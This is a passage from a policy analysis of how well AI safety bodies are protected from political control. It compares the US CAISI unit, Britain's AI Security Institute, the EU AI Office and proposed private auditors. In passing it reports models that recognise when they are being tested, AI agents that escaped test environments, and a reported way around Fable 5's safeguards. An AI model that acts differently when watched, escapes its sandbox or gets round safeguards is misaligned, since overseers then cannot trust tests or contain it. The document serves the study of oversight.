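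Congress had already changed the NRC's direction in a more ordinary way. In 2024, large majorities of both parties passed a law instructing it to license reactors more efficiently. Legislators voted on the change in public, and it applied to every applicant, so it is a good example of correcting a mandate without interfering in particular cases.

The recent pressure's effect on safety may stay invisible for a long time. Even if the chance of a meltdown rose tenfold, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 per reactor each year, the country's 94 reactors would still have a 62 percent chance of going ten years without one.

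The two countries' experience is a fairly good reason to keep AI testers away from a ministry that promotes the AI industry. The worst failures in both, the hidden accident estimate and the neglected tsunami warning, happened while the same government body was responsible for promotion and safety. But a new AI regulator that hired most of its staff from the old ministry, or from developers, could take years to behave differently.

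### Bodies that speak for future people

A few countries have created offices to protect people who cannot vote yet. These offices are useful for judging how long an insulated body can last, because the people they serve can never defend the offices.

Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner, retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from ministries and ask for time to examine a bill before the vote. Governments often need to pass a budget or other law by a deadline, so the threat of delay gave him bargaining power. His influence on particular laws is hard to trace, since he worked mainly by commenting on drafts. Members of parliament complained about the cost and about an outsider interfering in their work. When his five-year term ended in 2006, they did not appoint a successor, and in 2010 they abolished the post.

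Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007, with support from both government and opposition parties. The first, Sándor Fülöp, could investigate complaints against public authorities, demand documents and take part in court cases. His office supported opponents of a NATO radar station on a protected hill near Pécs, and a court cancelled the permit in 2010. That year Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority, which was enough to write a new constitution. In 2012 the future generations ombudsman became a deputy in a larger office, with fewer staff and a superior who held most of the formal powers. The same reorganization cut short the data protection commissioner's term, and the EU's court later ruled that this was unlawful.

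Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan warn that a central bank's independence may become fragile when politicians portray independent institutions as obstacles to the will of the people. A body for future generations is an easier target for this attack, because its stated purpose is to consider future people's interests alongside those of today's voters.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner serves for seven years, advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term. Public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations, but they can reject them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh first minister cancelled it in 2019. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so her influence on the decision is uncertain. Some Conservative politicians have called the office a waste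 of money and want to close it. The office has lasted, but the Labour Party, which created it, led every Welsh government during its first ten years.

Britain's Climate Change Committee recommends the levels of the country's carbon budgets, which are legal limits on emissions, and reports to parliament every year on progress. The Climate Change Act of 2008, which the House of Commons approved by 463 votes to 3, requires the government to keep emissions within these budgets. The committee cannot give orders, but the government has to explain why if it sets a budget at a different level from the one recommended. Ministers set the first six budgets at or very near the recommended levels. In 2019 parliament also adopted the committee's proposal to cut net emissions to zero by 2050, less than two months after the committee made it.

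British emissions have fallen to about half their 1990 level. The decline of coal explains much of this, and the fall began long before the committee existed. The committee has most clearly influenced the debate, since ministers, opponents and judges have all used its figures. It has kept its legal powers under prime ministers from both main parties, though governments left it without a permanent chair from 2023 to 2025. The agreement that produced it has since broken down. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the whole Act.

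### Why some bodies last

Two of these four bodies kept their powers and two lost them, and three other advisory bodies help narrow down the reasons. In Australia, a government hostile to climate policy took office in September 2013 and within days closed the Climate Commission, which an earlier government had set up without a statute. It also wanted to close the Climate Change Authority, which had a statute, but the Senate would not pass the bill. The authority survived with a fraction of its staff until a friendlier government revived it. The two bodies worked on the same subject and faced the same opponents, so the different results are good evidence that a statute helps when the government does not control the whole legislature.

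The US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science from 1972, under a board split equally between the two parties. It closed in 1995 after a new Republican majority that wanted to cut spending stopped funding it, although Congress never repealed its founding law. This precedent weakens the case for placing AI testers in an office within Congress.

| Possible reason for lasting | Cases that support it | Cases against it |
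|---|---|---|
| A founding statute | Australia's two climate bodies | Israel's commission, the Office of Technology Assessment |
| Little power to obstruct | The Welsh commissioner and the Climate Change Committee lasted; the Israeli and Hungarian offices had more power and lost it | The Office of Technology Assessment only gave advice |
| Support from several parties at the start | The Climate Change Committee | Hungary's ombudsman, the Office of Technology Assessment |
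| Visible usefulness | The Climate Change Committee | The Office of Technology Assessment, whose reports many legislators valued |
| Allies with a vote on its future | The Welsh commissioner, Australia's Climate Change Authority | None of these, but allies can lose elections |

Having allies with a vote is the most convincing explanation in the table for why bodies survive, though this is almost the same as saying that a body survives until enough people vote to close it. The more useful lesson is that early support does not last by itself. Hungary's ombudsman and Britain's climate law both began with broad agreement, and politicians turned against both when it became useful to them.

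The pattern for power is more troubling for AI because, if weak bodies last longer, a government may have to choose between a safety body that halts dangerous models and one that survives. Central banks are a strong counterexample, since they make very unpopular decisions and few governments have abolished their independence. But investors support central banks, and they would more likely oppose an AI regulator that halted models.

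Seven cases are too few to show which reason matters. Even among the four bodies for future generations and the climate, a trait unrelated to survival could easily seem to explain it. If two of the four have the trait by chance, the probability that they are exactly the two that lasted is 1 in 6. Someone who checks four unrelated traits of this kind has a 52 percent chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The seven are also cases that people write about, so a small office that closed quietly would probably be missing.

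### How much of this applies to AI

The evidence that independence improves performance applies poorly to AI, mainly because AI safety has no measured target. Athanasopoulos and his colleagues had up to 52 years of inflation figures from each of 155 countries, or roughly 8,000 yearly results. The Climate Change Committee can compare tonnes of emissions with a legal limit. The first AI safety institutes opened in late 2023, so even ten of them would have only about 30 years of combined experience by now, with no agreed measure of safety for any of those years.

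Central banks and AI safety bodies work in circumstances too different for a fair comparison. A central bank meets several times a year to make similar decisions about interest rates, and hundreds of economists can compare how different banks reacted to the same rise in oil prices. An AI safety body might make only one decision in a decade about a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon. If nothing goes wrong afterwards, the body may have made the right decision, been lucky, or not been needed.

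Koop and Hanretty's method could work better for AI than counting disasters, because it measures how well a body does its work. The EU will supply a suitable sample, since each of its 27 member states must have authorities to enforce the AI Act, and governments will probably protect them to different degrees. Researchers could ask people who deal with these authorities to rate them every year, but the results would depend heavily on who was asked. Koop and Hanretty preferred ratings from lawyers and economists, who may work for either side, to a survey of business executives, who might favour a lenient regulator. In AI, many of the best-informed experts work for developers. And the national authorities mostly oversee uses of AI such as hiring software, so good ratings for them would not prove that the same design suits a body that tests the most advanced models.

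Findings about political interference transfer much better to AI bodies, because they don't depend on what the body regulates. Politicians in Israel, Japan and Britain all used an expiring term or an empty post to interfere, and a minister could do the same to an AI body. Research has also found that governments turn to appointments after they have given up other controls, which is a reason to protect the choice of an AI body's director at least as carefully as the director's job security.

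Central banks seem to need ten years to become fully credible after large reforms. If an AI safety body took as long, it would have to make many of its most important decisions before developers had much reason to believe it.

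## What has happened to the AI safety bodies that governments have built?

The oldest government AI safety bodies are only three years old, but the American unit is already on its third name and Britain's institute is on its second. The EU's AI Office has kept its name but has had its main powers only since August.

### The American testing unit

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the institute, though no law required them to. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus from safety towards innovation, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

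The unit continued to test models and publish its findings. In September 2025 and May 2026 it released evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it reported significant security weaknesses in them. These reports suited a government that was competing with China, so they are poor evidence that the unit could have published something the White House disliked.

The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as CAISI director in April 2026, but he was out after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the White House removed him when it realized he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's account, which was that it had picked somebody else while Burns was still being onboarded.

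The government had a legitimate reason to hesitate, since Burns would have been testing his former employer and its rivals. But a published conflict-of-interest rule could have dealt with this before the appointment, and would have applied equally to former employees of every developer.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in charge. The administration gave no reason, although a Commerce official indicated that everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Even the central bank governors whom governments replaced for political reasons lasted far longer on average than either man.

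Between the two departures, the unit stopped publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Wall Street Journal's reporting, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who told it to stop. The officials feared that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. An executive order of 2 June had just required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Developers could voluntarily submit a model up to 30 days before its wider release, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

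Such worries could justify withholding some findings, but hardly every report. Some officials also thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. Members of the president's own party objected. Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder to abolish, but officials could still tell it what to publish unless the law also dealt with publication.

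The unit lost influence as well as its public voice. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. The Commerce Department took part but CAISI did not, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. By November, after the unit had become CAISSI, the White House had asked the unit's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the unit's findings to please the technology industry, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News.

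Closeness to the president might bring CAISSI money and influence, and the unit's history gives this argument some support. When it was further from the White House, officials left it out of a programme close to its own subject, and it cannot protect anyone if officials don't consult it. Testers with direct access to the president might hear about a decision in time to change it.

But this kind of influence depends on particular people staying in favour. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by June one senior AI adviser had left the White House, another was about to leave, and Cairncross had clashed with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. A testing unit that relied on one of these people could lose its influence within a week. The extra money had still not arrived by November.

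### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While the government's testing unit was losing directors, the administration used other powers against Anthropic, an AI developer with a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the president and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

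The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a tool whose maker can train it to refuse certain tasks. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument two to one in September. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that a supplier's motives don't matter under the law, only what it does to its product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to block uses the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. The dissenting judge, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, did not think that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law covers.

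A month earlier, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, had struck down a parallel designation under a narrower law that covers only sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after calling it a danger. The two courts were interpreting different laws, so the appeals court could uphold one designation without disputing her conclusion about the other.

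Part of this dispute was a technical question, whether Claude's built-in refusals made it unreliable in military use, and an independent testing body could help answer it. Instead, the official who had demanded new contract terms also decided whether the company that rejected them was a security risk. He may have been right about the risk, but people who suspected retaliation had no neutral finding to consult.

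### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from using Mythos 5, the company's most capable model, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

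The government had learned of a possible way around Fable's safeguards, which would give ordinary users Mythos's abilities. The warning came from a trusted partner, which *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified as Amazon. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too. It complained that the directive had not explained the concern in detail. It also said that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

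The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The government did not publish its evidence for imposing the ban or for ending it, so outsiders could not tell whether the ban had prevented serious attacks or been an overreaction to a minor flaw.

The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the administration, points out in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the Commerce Department acted before the government could have begun the classified tests in the June executive order. That order had given the department only a consultative role in designing those tests. Some people wondered whether the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic had influenced the ban, which the administration's allies denied. In the administration's favour, it also asked OpenAI,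 which was not part of the feud, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Speed was one clear advantage of direct political control here. If the flaw had been serious, attackers could have used it while a commission held hearings. The administration also withdrew a finished commercial product that millions of people were using, which time inconsistency predicts a government would be reluctant to do.

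A government's willingness to block models will make developers careful only if they also believe that safety work makes a block much less likely. In the earlier example, a developer earns 20 by releasing a model and can spend 10 on safety work. Let b be the chance that the government blocks a model whose developer skipped the work, and c the chance that it blocks one whose developer did the work. The developer does the work only if 20(1 − c) − 10 is greater than 20(1 − b), which means b − c must be more than one half.

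Suppose the government blocks 60 percent of careless developers' models and 5 percent of careful developers' models. A developer then expects a payoff of 9 if it does the safety work and 8 if it skips it, so it does the work. If weak evidence or political quarrels raise the share of careful developers' models that are blocked to 20 percent, the payoff from doing the work falls to 6. The developer then skips the work for the payoff of 8, even though the government has become more willing to block models. An insulated body could help by making fewer mistaken or politically motivated blocks, and by publishing its reasons so that developers know which safety work counts.

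Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law. A company in its position would prefer such a process, but the example shows why the public might too.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 the president created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its name, like CAISSI's, uses the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

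Since February, the Pentagon had blacklisted a developer, the Commerce Department had shut down the developer's models and then restored them, and White House officials had silenced the government's own testers. A single group with the president's backing could at least stop departments from contradicting one another. The president also said the group would consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and companies that run critical infrastructure. The White House has also asked a council of scientific advisers for a report on AI's risks.

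But the Force's main stated task is to keep America in the lead, and the president has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Like the old Atomic Energy Commission, the Force has to both promote a technology and protect the public from it. Its members also have other business with the companies, since Ferguson's commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI and Michael's department has been fighting Anthropic in court. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Ferguson has no more legal protection from dismissal than the other members. The Force may still treat developers fairly, but a company that thinks it has been treated unfairly will have to appeal to the same people or go to court.

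### Britain's institute

British ministers created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without an act of Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to national security risks. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that the narrower remit left out bias, discrimination and wider harms to society, and that critics asked whose concerns the institute now served.

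The change has some merit, because whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a clearer question than whether it is good for society, and other regulators already deal with discrimination. But ministers set the new scope by themselves and could change it just as easily, for instance to exclude a danger that embarrassed a favoured company.

In other ways the institute has prospered. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISSI's. It survived a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026. It publishes reports on what advanced models can do and gives away its testing software, Inspect, which testers elsewhere could keep using if a future government closed the institute.

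The institute has no power over developers, and if one refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Rost, who rated six AI governance arrangements on six criteria, judged the institute to be "failing" on its ability to correct or halt AI systems, but "adequate" on accountability because it publishes so much. Rost acknowledges that these are one person's ratings. A law requiring the institute to disclose every refusal would be a modest first step. It would not force companies to cooperate, but they would have to explain themselves in public.

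Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. A proposed Frontier AI Bill would make testing mandatory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026, and the AI minister's announcement in October included no new power over developers. Even mandatory testing would have limits. Rost cites research in which models recognized that they were being tested with up to 80 percent accuracy.

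International cooperation has also become less reliable. In Seoul in May 2024, governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes to share the work of testing, but the United States later withdrew from joint testing commitments. This is a practical as well as a diplomatic problem for Britain, because the companies whose models it most needs to test are American.

### The EU's AI Office

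The EU has taken nearly the opposite approach to Britain's. The European Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, restrict or recall it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office does most of this work, but the Commission makes the decisions.

The Commission reportedly plans proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents escaped from test environments. These cases could show how well it resists American pressure. If it opened them and then dropped them during trade talks, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the evidence had been weak or the commissioners had made a bargain. A published explanation from the office's own investigators would help outsiders judge.

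Other parts of the AI Act already show signs of pressure. Rost cites research finding that American lobbying for deregulation had influenced the EU's priorities in carrying out the law. The EU has also postponed several important duties, with some final deadlines now in late 2027. Another explanation for the delay is that the organizations writing the technical standards were late, which left companies without standards to follow. The postponed duties mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, rather than the general-purpose models that the AI Office oversees.

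National governments have been slow as well. By the August 2025 deadline, 14 of the 27 member states had not named any authority to enforce the Act. A government can quietly avoid enforcing a law by not naming an enforcer, without giving a regulator an improper order.

### What the three have in common

The table shows how the bodies compared in early December 2026.

| | CAISSI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
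|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decision, no founding statute | Ministerial decision, no founding statute | Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act |
| Who can dismiss the head | Commerce Department, in practice also the White House | The government department it belongs to | European Commission |
| Funding | $10 million a year | Roughly $80 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
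| Power to publish | Stopped in June 2026 on White House instructions | Publishes often, but ministers could stop it | The Commission decides, subject to confidentiality rules |
| Power to compel developers | None | None | Documents, evaluations, fines, restrictions and recalls |

The heads of all three bodies could be removed without a vote in any legislature. No government has tried removal protection for an AI safety body, so these histories cannot show whether it works. They also cannot show whether political control has made AI more dangerous, because nobody knows what the unpublished American reports contained, or whether a developer would have changed anything after reading about them.

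Within a year, American officials replaced the director of the country's AI safety body, stopped its reports, renamed it and asked its staff to report to a different office, all without asking Congress. This case shows that a government can make such changes to an unprotected body, but not that governments usually do.

Britain's experience is harder to interpret. Its institute may be free because politicians respect it, or because it has not yet found anything they badly wanted to hide. Three calm years are weak evidence either way, since an AI body that faced political pressure as often as the average central bank would have a 73 percent chance of getting through three years without any. The institute's survival under two governing parties is more encouraging, but both parties wanted it to exist, so it has not yet been tested by a government that didn't.

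The comparison also gives little reason to think that a body must choose between political favour and having money or legal power. Britain's institute got its large budget because ministers liked it, and the AI Office got its powers from a law that ministers and European legislators agreed on. Politicians gave all these bodies what they have, but could take it back more easily from some than from others. Amending the AI Act, for example, would be much slower than sending an email to CAISSI.

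### A Department of AI

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US Department of Artificial Intelligence with far more power than any of these bodies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress.

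The department would have great power and little insulation from politics. A federal department's secretary normally belongs to the president's cabinet, and the president can dismiss them at any time. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress could not change that for an official who licenses private companies. The Commerce Department's export controls affected two models for less than three weeks, but a Department of AI would make a similar decision about every advanced model. A president feuding with one developer could tell the secretary to refuse its next application.

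How long the pause lasted and what replaced it would also depend largely on the president. The pause would end when the department issued its rules, so a president who thought AI warnings were a hoax could appoint a secretary to issue weak rules quickly. A president who wanted the pause to continue could have the secretary issue none, even though Congress had voted for a temporary pause. The ban on superintelligence would be harder to evade because it would be permanent, but somebody would still have to decide which systems met the definition.

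The bill's supporters could reply that a power this large should belong to someone voters can hold responsible, which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning. They could also reduce the danger without protecting the secretary from dismissal. Congress could set a deadline for the safety rules and specify what they must include at a minimum. It could also require the department to publish its test results and its reasons for each refusal, and let developers challenge refusals in court. These requirements would still apply if the president dismissed the secretary and appointed a new one.

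## Can independence be placed outside government?

Congress can no longer protect the head of a federal AI licensing agency from dismissal by the president, but the president cannot dismiss people who work for a private organization. Several proposals from 2026 rely on this difference. They would move the testing of AI models, and sometimes the writing of safety rules, to private bodies under public supervision.

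### The argument from the Slaughter ruling

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, begins with the older argument that government agencies pay civil service salaries and take years to write rules, while AI experts are expensive and the technology changes within months. He thinks the administration's actions against Anthropic in 2026 added another reason for third-party regulation, the need for protection from politics. The usual American remedy would have been an independent commission, which industry leaders repeatedly endorsed before Congress in 2023. Since the Slaughter ruling, Congress has had to choose between an agency that the president controls and a system that gives part of the work to private regulators.

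Private regulators would still depend on the government for a licence or a contract. But a licence that lasts several years gives officials fewer chances to interfere than daily control of a testing unit. In the arrangement Wilf-Townsend imagines, nobody could fire the auditor's leaders "by letter on a Friday evening", and the government could end the auditor's contract only through a formal process. Private auditors could also help outsiders judge the government's claims. When the Commerce Department banned Fable 5, the evidence was secret, and the public had only the company's self-interested reply to weigh against it.

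The argument is also relevant to people who don't want less regulation. Wilf-Townsend expects that a few AI developers may come to account for much of a country's stock market, prestige and government contracts. Officials would then be tempted to do favours for these companies, and auditors with long contracts could make enforcement more reliable.

He concedes that auditors may please the companies that pay them, and that an ineffective auditor's approval can make a developer look safer than it is. He also concedes that national security reviews would have to stay with the government. He thinks absolute independence is neither possible nor desirable, because the public needs some control over such an important industry. He adds that a badly built private system could easily be worse than a well-structured public agency.

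The case for placing independence outside government is strongest for routine testing, where an outside expert can produce evidence without forcing anyone to act. It also depends on how hard the law makes it to revoke an auditor's licence, because a government that can do so as easily as it can dismiss an official has given up little control.

### A FINRA for AI

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor. American stockbrokers belong to one called FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Congress has used the same model for the electricity grid and horse racing. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how an SRO could work for AI.

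Membership would be compulsory for any American company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or basic computer calculations. Only a handful of models on the market in July 2026 met that threshold. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. The government supervisor would update the threshold, because existing members might otherwise set it to suit themselves.

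Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors, so no company would be guaranteed a seat once membership had grown. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. Thomas considers this the strongest available protection from changes of government.

A small independent majority is a weak defence if the industry votes together. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. If a rule needs a majority of all 22, the ten industry governors need only one public governor to block it, and two to pass a rule of their own. Thomas would also require new independent governors to win majorities among both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. This should produce governors whom developers respect, but on a board split like FINRA's,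 five industry governors could keep out anyone they thought too strict.

A charge on computing providers, the companies that rent out the computers on which AI runs, would fund the body. Providers would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to stop paying. The supervisor would approve the budget, and the law would set a minimum and maximum charge as a percentage of spending on computing. If the limits were 0.1 and 0.3 percent and customers spent $200 billion a year, the body would receive between $200 million and $600 million. Even a hostile supervisor could then cut its income by at most two-thirds. However, the body would lose income whenever a strict decision reduced the use of AI.

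Staff would audit developers and test every model before use, including those a company kept for its own use. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Thomas expects members to support enforcement against one another, since each rule costs some companies more than it costs their rivals. That incentive is weaker when a rule would be expensive for all of them.

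The Constitution limits how much of this a private body can do alone. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, an SRO's rules cannot take effect without government approval. According to Thomas, some courts have indicated that the government supervisor must also be able to edit the rules, and giving the SRO sole enforcement power would raise similar problems. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, as the government's testing unit was then called, and keep it in the Commerce Department. The supervisor could ask the SRO for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. The law would limit the subjects on which it could edit rules, and would let courts review disputes.

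A president who controls the SRO's supervisor could block any new safety rule, but could not dismiss the SRO's board for testing a favoured company's model or finding something wrong with it. An SRO would therefore protect testing better than rule-making. The law could also add a duty to publish the test results.

Thomas accepts that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same high salaries, industry funding and quick procedures. He prefers an SRO partly because Congress has repeatedly combined these features in SROs but never in a direct regulator.

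### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Google proposed a FINRA-style body for AI in June 2026, which it called a FARO. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous biological, cyber and deceptive capabilities, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to release a model in the United States.

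Hassabis wants industry to fund a board of independent technical experts. Thomas thinks governors need political judgment and experience of challenging companies more than scientific fame, because the staff would design the tests. Expert governors could spot a bad test more easily, but the best-qualified often have ties to developers.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a third version, which Eastland and Cook described for Bloomberg that month. This version would create an independent regulator that reported to the SEC. The SEC has long supervised such bodies, but Thomas points out that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help build a weapon. The plan left undecided which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it and how closely the SEC would oversee it.

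In July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan and the president had not yet seen it. The administration does not appear to have announced a decision since. In September Bessent told a House committee that large AI laboratories must not gain "regulatory capture" (Yeni Şafak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). He has since joined the Super Intelligence Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The administration's main public step on outside checks has been a voluntary accord with developers.

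The president could start part of this without Congress. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary body and protect its members from antitrust suits. Agencies could then buy AI only from developers that followed its standards. But making membership compulsory and the rules binding would take a new law. Without one, the next president could probably drop the arrangement easily.

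### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private assessor that the government licenses to check a developer's safety practices. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed an early version. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several private bodies would compete to certify them, with safeguards to stop these bodies from competing by lowering their standards.

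The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bill before Congress that would make checks by such organizations compulsory for the biggest companies. It would cover developers that over three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it would fix and 30 days to publish the report. It could remove sensitive details, but would have to say what kind of information it had removed and why.

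The bill also creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to prove that they were independent of the AI industry and that their methods were adequate. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended changes. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. But the bill also protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the main penalty for carelessness would be losing the licence.

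The standard they would apply is weak, because a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, releasing the unsafe model brought benefits of 50 and expected harm of 30, although the developer could have removed the harm by spending 10. If all that harm were catastrophic, a verifier following the bill would approve the model, just as the government that could not keep its promise did. The under secretary could require more in the rules for developers' safety plans, but Congress could solve the problem more reliably by requiring developers to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

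Verifiers could not halt a model themselves. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on fresh evidence. Developers could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

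These rules would improve on what happened in June because the Commerce Department would have had to give Anthropic and Congress a preliminary reason for banning Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the ban lasted only 18 days, so it could have remained a provisional order throughout, which courts could have reviewed at the time only on constitutional grounds. The secretary would have had to publish the reasons for lifting it early but not those for imposing it. An official could also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as a supplier's unreliability.

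### An exposed under secretary

The under secretary would have very little protection. A single line in the bill's definitions creates the post and lets the commerce secretary fill it. The bill sets no qualifications or fixed term and does not restrict dismissal. Even the weak statute described earlier gave the head of its AI body a four-year term. The bill also provides no budget or special powers to hire experts, and its registration fees may cover only the cost of registration.

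This official would nevertheless write most of the important rules, within 180 days of the law's passage. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but could not lower them. A lenient appointee could therefore release some companies from their duties, and a stricter successor could not reimpose those duties by lowering the thresholds. For emergency orders, the commerce secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need their agreement.

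Suppose a verifier reports that the flagship model of a company the president favours is unacceptably risky. The secretary cannot dismiss the verifier's head, but can press the under secretary to revoke the verifier's licence on the grounds that new technology has made its methods obsolete. If the under secretary refuses, the secretary can appoint someone else. Congress could make this harder by requiring an expert panel to agree to any revocation and by letting the verifier keep working while a court reviews the decision.

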